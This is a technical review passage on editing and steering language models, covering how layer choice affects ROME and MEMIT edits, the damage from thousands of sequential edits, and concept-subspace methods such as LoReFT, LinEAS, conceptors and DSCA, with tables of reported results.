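In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing predicts the best layer to edit. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one with ROME at several layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). The results were similar for MEMIT and fine-tuning, and for variants of the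 task such as erasing a fact. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variance.

The choice of layer matters less than the 94.7% figure suggests. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance must come from the difference between the last layer and the rest. Editing the last layer fails because ROME changes the value at the subject's token, and no attention step remains after that layer to move it to the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues likewise found that editing late MLPs worked considerably worse than editing the ones they had selected. Tracing may therefore help find a good range of layers for facts in general, even though it doesn't help choose a layer for a particular fact.

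Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to do so, which would let an edit at one layer override information from others. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) also asks why editing a few layers works at all if a model can retrieve a fact through several redundant pathways. It attributes the success to a mechanism that different edits share, so a successful edit at a layer may reveal more about the editing method than about where the model stored the fact.

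The same caution applies to choosing layers by geometry. Separation curves and cosines between layers measure where information is and how it changes, as tracing does. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) describes an editor that picks a layer for each fact, using the strength of the MLP's activation and the size of the required change, and edits that layer and its two neighbours. Given Hase and colleagues' results, such a rule needs to be compared with editing one fixed range of layers for all facts. Geometry may still be useful for deciding what to write once an editor has chosen the layers.

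### What later layers do with an edit

An edit's effect can grow as it passes through the model. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) compared activations before and after edits made with a method that targets the circuits a model uses for reasoning. The activations became less similar with depth, most strongly in the middle and late layers. The edited entity's median rank among the tokens at the final layer improved from 1,072 to 34. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) also found that the main changes began at the edited layer and continued after it. The effect can grow this way even if δ itself is transported poorly, because later layers respond to the new fact by computing different things.

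A successful edit doesn't always reach the computations that should depend on it. In *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026), edits to ordinary transformers succeeded 100% of the time on the edited fact but hardly propagated further. Edits propagated well in models with an addressable memory that the computation reads again. This suggests that even with better alignment between layers, a later step can't use a new fact if the weights it relies on still hold the old one.

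Edited facts also seem more fragile than learned ones. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports that edits survive fine-tuning better when it changes only layers far from the edited one. Retention of facts from the original training depended less on which layers the researchers fine-tuned. The researchers hypothesize that an edit is concentrated in the edited layer, while ordinary knowledge is spread over several. If so, spreading an edit over five layers might make it more durable, but the hypothesis is based mainly on single-layer methods and doesn't establish this.

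### Thousands of edits

Suresh and Hariharan reproduced AlphaEdit's main scores at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. At 5,000 edits, efficacy, generalisation and specificity had fallen to 47–51%, the level of guessing, in all four models tested. But by 10,000 edits, GPT-J's efficacy was back at 97.8%. More edits are unlikely to repair a ruined model, so part of the drop may be an evaluation error, a possibility they leave open. The decline in general ability is easier to believe because it was more gradual. Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1.

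AlphaEdit also failed on Gemma-2-2B, with an efficacy of 45% after 2,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan think the likely cause is that Gemma 2 normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, so the vector added differs from the one AlphaEdit computed. If they are right, the method's assumptions can fail within a single layer, before the edit is carried to other layers.

Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, looked for side effects of editing on 174 unedited facts. For each fact, Anand gave Qwen2.5-7B a passage that contradicted the model's own answer and measured how strongly the model preferred one of the two answers over the other. After 1,000 MEMIT edits, these preferences varied only 62% as much between facts as they had before editing, and their strength predicted less well whether the model was right. The model's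 MMLU score fell only from 0.628 to 0.605.

MEMIT had edited five layers, so Anand restored the original weights and applied each layer's update separately. Any one update alone left the spread at 97–103% of its original value. Removing any one of the five from the full edit raised the spread to 79–85%. The harm therefore comes from combining the updates, and an editor who checked each layer separately would have missed it. This differs from the toxicity edits in GPT-2 Medium, where the effects on word probabilities roughly added up, possibly because MEMIT fits each update to what the earlier ones left undone, which makes the five depend on each other.

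Some combinations of editor and model did far worse. Qwen2.5-7B edited with AlphaEdit and Mistral-7B edited with MEMIT both fell to chance on MMLU after 1,000 edits, while measured edit success stayed at 100%. Park and colleagues also applied 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Qwen2.5-7B, but their measure of general ability only dropped from 28.9 to 28.1. That score was already low before editing, so it had less room to fall. The implementations may also differ. Anand estimated the key statistics from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, which could matter especially for AlphaEdit because its projection depends on which eigenvalues fall below the cut-off.

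## Editors confined to a concept subspace

MEMIT and similar editors optimise a new vector for every fact, and that vector can point anywhere in the residual stream. Another way to limit side effects is to estimate a concept's subspace first, then change only the part of each activation that lies inside it. Editing several layers this way also requires deciding whether they can use the same subspace.

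### Counterfactual concept subspaces

On the blog Gojiberries, Gaurav Sood proposed an editor of this kind, based on counterfactual concept subspaces. It starts from pairs of texts that differ only in the concept, such as a respectful and a curt version of the same reply. At each layer, the researcher would then:

1. Record the difference between the two activations in every pair.
2. Whiten the differences, so that directions with a lot of variance don't dominate.
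3. Keep the k strongest directions as the columns of a matrix U.
4. Learn a small map or a low-rank weight update that can change activations only within the span of U.

Sood (2025), in *One Concept at a Time*, gives a longer version without the whitening step. The edit at one layer is

S(h) = h + UBUᵀ(h − μ)

where μ is a reference mean and B is a learned k × k matrix. With k = 8, B has only 64 entries. The part of h outside the subspace stays exactly the same. Setting B = −I replaces the concept coordinates with those of the mean.

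Several earlier methods fit this template. Whitening first, keeping only the direction of the difference in means and setting B = −I gives LEACE for a two-class concept. The weight-update version would add UA, with A learned, to a matrix M that writes to the residual stream. Setting A = −UᵀM instead gives (I − UUᵀ)M, which is the edit ProFS makes to remove toxicity.

Sood also proposes checks that can rule out an edit. A few directions should explain most of the differences within the pairs, and the subspaces computed from two halves of the pairs should have small principal angles between them. Moving along the directions should track the concept, but not text length, topic or other concepts. If a concept clearly fails these checks, the researcher should conclude that the model has no clean subspace for it.

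This design has no reported experiments, so nobody knows how many concepts would pass or how specific the edits would be. The guarantee about the rest of the activation covers only the edited layer, because later layers compute from the changed activation and may change anything else.

The basic design fits each layer separately. Sood mentions concatenating the activations of several layers into one long vector as an alternative, but this doesn't make the layers share a basis. With 32 layers of width 4,096, each concatenated direction has 131,072 coordinates. Each layer's 4,096 coordinates form a separate vector that can point in a different direction at every layer, much like the decoder vectors of a crosscoder. Editing would also be awkward, because the concept coordinates needed for an early edit would depend on layers that haven't run yet. To look for one basis in the same 4,096 coordinates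 at every layer, one would instead stack the layers' differences as separate rows of one matrix.

### What sharing a basis would save

For a model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and k = 8, the options compare as follows:

| Design | Numbers stored | Measurement that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| One basis for all layers | 32,768 | Angles between all pairs of layers are about as small as between two estimates at one layer |
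| One basis for each of four blocks of layers | 131,072 | Angles are small within blocks and jump at the boundaries, and the boundaries recur on new texts |
| One basis per layer | 1,048,576 | Split-half estimates agree at each layer, but angles between layers are clearly larger |

An early edit can also change what later layers write, so an editor should compare the outputs under each design instead of relying on the angles alone.

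Sharing one subspace across layers saves little storage compared with the 7 or 8 billion weights in a model of this size. Accuracy would be a better reason to share, because pooling layers could average out some of the estimation noise. But the estimates at every layer come from the same texts, so their errors are related and 32 layers don't provide 32 times as much data.

Blocks help only if directions stay nearly the same across their layers. Suppose a concept has one direction, which drifts steadily, with a cosine of 0.89 between neighbouring layers. In a block of five layers, ablating the middle layer's direction at all five would leave 61% of the length of the concept difference at the first and last layers. Ablating all five layers' directions at every layer would cover the block, but it would take as much storage as five separate bases and remove five dimensions at each layer instead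 of one.

Using a fitted map to carry one basis between layers takes even more storage. A full linear map has 16.8 million entries, as many as 512 bases of eight directions each, so it saves storage only if it works for more than 512 concepts.

### Subspaces learned from a task

*ReFT* (2024), short for representation fine-tuning, tested a close relative of Sood's edit. Its main method, LoReFT, freezes the model and learns the change

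Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The r orthonormal rows of R span the subspace. Multiplying both sides by R gives RΦ(h) = Wh + b, so the edit replaces the activation's coordinates in the subspace with new ones computed from the whole activation. The activation's component perpendicular to the subspace stays the same. Ablation is the special case in which W and b are zero.

Gradient descent adjusts R, W and b to improve performance on a task. LoReFT applies the edit to a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt, at layers the researcher selects. In models with up to 13 billion parameters, it trained 15–65 times fewer parameters than LoRA, the usual low-rank method for updating weights. It also achieved the best results on commonsense reasoning, instruction following and language understanding.

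Every ReFT intervention has independent parameters by definition. ReFT allows them to be tied across token positions within a layer, but not across layers. With r = 4, a rank that *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes as competitive on a steering benchmark, editing all 32 layers would take 1,048,704 parameters. Sharing R across layers would only reduce this to 540,800, because each layer would still need its own W and b.

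The results show that a few dimensions per layer are enough for a useful edit, but not that these dimensions match across layers. As with the vectors trained for mathematical reasoning, training may find a different solution at each layer. One could test this by forcing all layers to use the same R and measuring how much performance drops. One could also measure the principal angles between the subspaces learned at different layers, and compare them with the angles between subspaces from two training runs at the same layer.

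### Fitting all the layers together

Edits at several layers affect each other, so fitting each one to the unmodified model can go wrong. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, introduce LinEAS, which trains all the edits jointly. At layer l it applies

T_l(z) = ω_l ⊙ z + b_l

which rescales and shifts each coordinate separately. To reduce toxicity, they run toxic sentences through the edited model and non-toxic sentences through the original. For each coordinate at each layer, they sort the two sets of values, pair them in order and average the squared differences. Training minimises the sum over all coordinates and layers, so a change at layer 5 also counts for what it does at layer 20.

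They used 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations on a difficult set of prompts, followed by the MMLU score:

| Method | Qwen-1.5B | Gemma2-2B | DeepSeek-7B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 23.1 / 61.0 | 13.4 / 53.0 | 18.6 / 48.3 | 25.2 / 74.3 |
| Mean differences added at all layers | 5.8 / 37.7 | 2.4 / 26.9 | 0.3 / 23.1 | 9.3 / 48.6 |
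| ReFT | 18.2 / 58.8 | 11.2 / 49.0 | 10.4 / 35.6 | 20.4 / 70.4 |
| Maps fitted layer by layer (Lin-AcT) | 13.9 / 60.1 | 7.8 / 52.4 | 11.1 / 47.7 | 16.0 / 73.6 |
| LinEAS | 12.7 / 60.0 | 4.0 / 52.2 | 12.1 / 48.1 | 15.4 / 73.6 |

LinEAS clearly beat Lin-AcT in Gemma2-2B, but elsewhere the two were close. They differ in more than joint training, because Rodríguez and colleagues applied each method at whichever type of component suited it best.

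Adding a difference in means at every layer badly damaged all four models, probably because each layer's difference already includes the contributions of earlier layers. Across 28 layers, differences of equal length would add up to 28 times the length of one if they all pointed in the same direction, but only about 5.3 times if they were all perpendicular. Good alignment therefore makes repeated addition riskier. Ablation doesn't have this problem, because removing the same direction twice in a row has the same effect as removing it once.

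LinEAS can also penalise the number of coordinates it changes. In Qwen-7B, changing about 1% of them reduced toxicity as much as changing all of them, and general performance improved slightly. With a further penalty for each layer used, training on five unrelated concepts in Gemma2-2B repeatedly favoured the same few layers. But the favoured positions were 14–16 under one setting and 5, 8 and 9 under another, so the choice of layers depends partly on the penalty.

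Edits trained this way also combined better. Rodríguez and colleagues trained separate maps for pairs of concepts such as "elephant" and "football", then applied both. At best, both concepts appeared in 19% of the texts, compared with 1.3% for Lin-AcT and 17% when they asked the model to include both.

LinEAS doesn't confine its edits to a concept subspace, and it treats every input alike. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) adds a small classifier at each layer to set the strength of the edit for each input. Sood suggests keeping LinEAS's joint training but replacing each layer's map with an edit inside that layer's concept subspace. This untested change would separate the benefit of joint training from that of confinement.

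### Conceptors

A conceptor is a soft version of a projection. Let R now be the average of xxᵀ over a set of activations x. The conceptor is

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

A conceptor multiplies each eigenvector of R, the correlation matrix of the activations, by σ/(σ + α⁻²), where σ is the eigenvector's eigenvalue. A larger α, called the aperture, keeps more of each direction. At α = 10, the conceptor keeps 99% of a direction with σ = 1 and half of one with σ = 0.01.

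*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds a conceptor C for each layer from 100 pairs of sentences with opposite sentiment, political leaning or signs of depression. It pools both sides of each pair, so the conceptor describes all the sentences together instead of the difference between the sides. It applies the conceptor at one layer at a time, replacing the hidden state h with βCh or a mixture of h and βCh.

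On 500 new prompts, they counted how often steering raised a classifier's score for the concept:

| Concept and model | Conceptor | Adding the mean activation | Adding the mean minus that of random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Gemma-2-2B | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Political leaning, Gemma-2-2B | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Depression, Gemma-2-2B | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Sentiment, Gemma-2-9B | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
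| Political leaning, Gemma-2-9B | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Depression, Gemma-2-9B | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

With 500 prompts, the standard error of each figure is about 0.02, so only the results for sentiment and for political leaning in the larger model are clear. The baselines don't include the usual difference in means between the two sides. The mixture produced degenerate text in 13% of configurations, compared with 58% and 30% for the baselines and 38% for full replacement, which usually steered more strongly.

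The conceptors are also less specific than the name "concept subspace" suggests. At α = 10, the eigenvalues of the Gemma conceptors added up to 196–198, close to the maximum of 200 possible with 200 training sentences. They therefore kept almost every direction that the sentences used, including directions for grammar and topic.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues recommend choosing a layer by the average eigenvalue of C, called the quota. Across layers, the quota often correlated strongly with how well a classifier could detect the concept (up to r = 0.96). However, it doesn't use the labels, so randomly relabelling the sentences wouldn't change it. It measures how widely the activations vary, which may coincide with the presence of the concept but doesn't locate it. Longer activations also raise the quota, so a useful control would test how well activation length alone predicts the classifier's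 accuracy.

Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, tested how much the fitted matrix contributes to steering. They used the complement, I − C, which should weaken a concept:

F(h) = m + β(I − C)(h − m)

Here m is the mean activation on texts with the concept, and β was 2. C shrank no direction by more than 17%, so after doubling, all 21 fitted maps stretched every direction by a factor of at least 1.66. The control used the same m and β but left out C.

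Including C changed the text in 285 of 480 paired responses from three models, but it didn't reliably change how strongly the responses expressed the trait in any of the 12 combinations of model and trait. The average differences ranged from −4.75 to 5.25 points out of 100, and every confidence interval included zero. C may still have a real effect, particularly at larger apertures, which weren't tested on generated text. Even so, comparing a subspace edit only with the unedited model can't show that the subspace mattered.

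Soft filtering doesn't erase a concept either. I − C has an inverse, so a new classifier can undo the filtering by adjusting its weights. Razdan and Balamurugan found an average balanced accuracy of 0.893 both before and after filtering, while LEACE reduced it to 0.663 on new data.

### Keeping separate edits apart

*DSCA* (Das and Jena, 2026) gives each concept its own subspace so that edits to different concepts don't interfere. It edits models that take images and text, working on one combined image-text representation rather than at every layer. It groups inputs into clusters, treats each cluster as a concept, and uses principal component analysis to find the cluster's main directions Rₖ. Each concept has its own LoReFT-style edit, and a router selects which edits to apply to an input.

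The proof of non-interference is short. Concept j's edit adds some vector Rⱼᵀa. Its effect within concept i's subspace is

RᵢᵀRᵢRⱼᵀa

If the two subspaces are perpendicular, RᵢRⱼᵀ = 0, so the edit for j doesn't change the activation's coordinates in subspace i. If they overlap, ‖RᵢRⱼᵀ‖² is the sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles between them. Let ε be the largest such value over all pairs, and let Γ be an upper bound on the combined length of all the other edits. The interference from those edits is then at most Γ√ε, which is 5.5% of Γ at ε = 0.003 and 32% at ε = 0.1.

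Das and Jena's proof doesn't fully cover DSCA, which multiplies each coordinate of the edit by a gate between 0 and 1. This can move the edit out of its subspace, but the proof assumes it stays inside. Suppose one subspace lies along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1). Gates of 1 and 0 turn an edit of (1, 1) into (1, 0), which has half of its squared length in the other subspace. Applying the gates to the edit's coordinates within its subspace would fix this.

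The bound also depends on the largest overlap, but Das and Jena report an average, which is about 0.003. With 30 concepts, one pair could share an entire direction without raising the average above 0.003.

At most 32 concept subspaces can be mutually perpendicular if each has the maximum of 128 dimensions and the combined representation has 4,096, as the language model in LLaVA-1.5-7B does. A 33rd would raise the average overlap to at least 0.125. The reported value is therefore possible only if the edits fall into a few dozen concepts or if many subspaces have fewer than 128 dimensions. The latter is plausible because DSCA creates a subspace from as few as 32 examples, too few to determine 128 directions.

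After 1,000 edits to LLaVA-1.5-7B, the method preserved 96.9% of the edits on a visual question-answering test, compared with 92.9% for the best alternative. Answers to unrelated questions about images stayed the same 98.2% of the time, compared with 96.4%. Without the step that keeps the subspaces perpendicular, edit success fell from 98.0% to 95.8%, and the loss on unrelated inputs rose from 0.5 to 2.8. This ablation is better evidence for the role of overlap than the correlation Das and Jena found between overlap and forgetting (r ≈ 0.94), because the ablation changed the method directly.

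Perpendicular subspaces may not match the concepts people want to edit. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found a mean squared cosine of about 0.34 between ten-dimensional subspaces for sentiment and depression. That makes ε about 3.4, for which the bound exceeds Γ and says nothing. (Part of this overlap probably comes from the mean activation, which they didn't subtract. One shared direction out of ten contributes 0.1.)

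DSCA avoids overlap by removing from each new subspace what earlier ones cover. If the sentiment subspace were built first, the depression subspace would lose whatever the two concepts share. In SUIT, Park and colleagues also give up some coverage to make edits more specific, by keeping edits away from directions that many entities share.

Extending DSCA to several layers could require the editor to separate concepts again at each layer. Concepts that are perpendicular at one layer may overlap at another unless the layers' representations differ only by a rotation.

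### Layers with no subspace to share

A concept may not have a subspace in every layer, so anyone editing a model should check this before comparing the concept's subspaces across layers. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, studied how Llama-3-8B infers a relation, such as country to capital, from 12 examples in a prompt. They shuffled the examples' answers to break the relation. Then, one layer at a time, they copied the last token's activation from the run on the intact prompt into the run on the shuffled prompt.

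At layers 0–14, this restored almost none of the lost accuracy. The effect appeared at layers 15–20 and rose steeply after layer 21. So at the last token, the early layers had no usable subspace for the relation. A basis estimated there would capture noise or some other difference between the prompts, and pooling it with later layers would make a shared basis worse.

Tang and colleagues copied only the last token, so the relation may still be present in earlier layers at other tokens, such as those in the examples. An editor therefore has to choose layers and token positions together.

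At layer 30, they built a subspace from the directions that vary most closely with the output vectors of the correct answers. It had 73 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions:

| Activation copied at layer 30 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40.0% |
| 73-dimensional subspace | 60.5% |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% |
| Whole activation | 65.5% |
| Intact prompt | 66.0% |

The subspace recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy. In a related test, copying it from a prompt with a different relation made the model follow that relation in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same size. But layer 30 is the second-to-last layer, and the method selects directions linked to the answers, so the subspace may carry the answer itself as much as the relation.

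The dimensions outside the subspace can also matter. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues added the effect of the examples to a prompt that had no examples. When the effect came from 12 examples, adding only the part outside the subspace gave 58% accuracy, compared with about 66% for the part inside it and 75% for the full model.

They also fitted a new subspace at every layer. Swapping the whole activation began to change the relation in the middle layers, before swapping the subspace did. The fitted directions did not yet capture the information there, possibly because a method based on output vectors suits late layers better. An estimated subspace can therefore fail at a layer where the concept is already present and usable.

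For subspace edits, copying activations is a better guide to usable layers than the quota because it measures an effect on the output, but it doesn't identify the best layer to edit. Causal tracing also copies activations, and Hase and colleagues found that its results were almost no help in predicting where fact edits would succeed. A reasonable procedure is to rule out layers where copying has no effect or split-half estimates are unstable, then compare actual edits at the rest.

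### Choosing the subspace during training

These editors have to find a concept wherever training happened to put it, but someone training the model can choose the location. Sparse Concept Anchoring does this by pulling labelled examples of a concept towards a chosen direction or subspace during training. In safety training, concept concentration similarly aims to make harmful content easier to isolate with a linear edit. Linear edits can't in general remove a concept cleanly if the model represents it nonlinearly.

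In a transformer, one could apply the idea to every layer by adding a penalty such as

λ Σ_l ‖(I − P)m_l‖² / ‖m_l‖²

where m_l is the difference in means at layer l and P projects onto the chosen subspace. If the penalty reached zero, the difference in means would lie in the same subspace at every layer, and one basis would be enough to remove it. By the result behind LEACE, no linear classifier could then detect a two-class concept from the rest of the activation. Layers where the concept is absent would need to be left out, because there m_l is mostly noise.

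The model could still encode the concept nonlinearly outside the chosen subspace, and the constraint might make it worse at its main task. If each concept takes eight dimensions, a 4,096-dimensional residual stream has room for at most 512 perpendicular subspaces. A fair test would be to train the same model with and without the penalty, look for the concept outside the chosen subspace with a nonlinear classifier, and compare one shared edit with separate edits at each layer.
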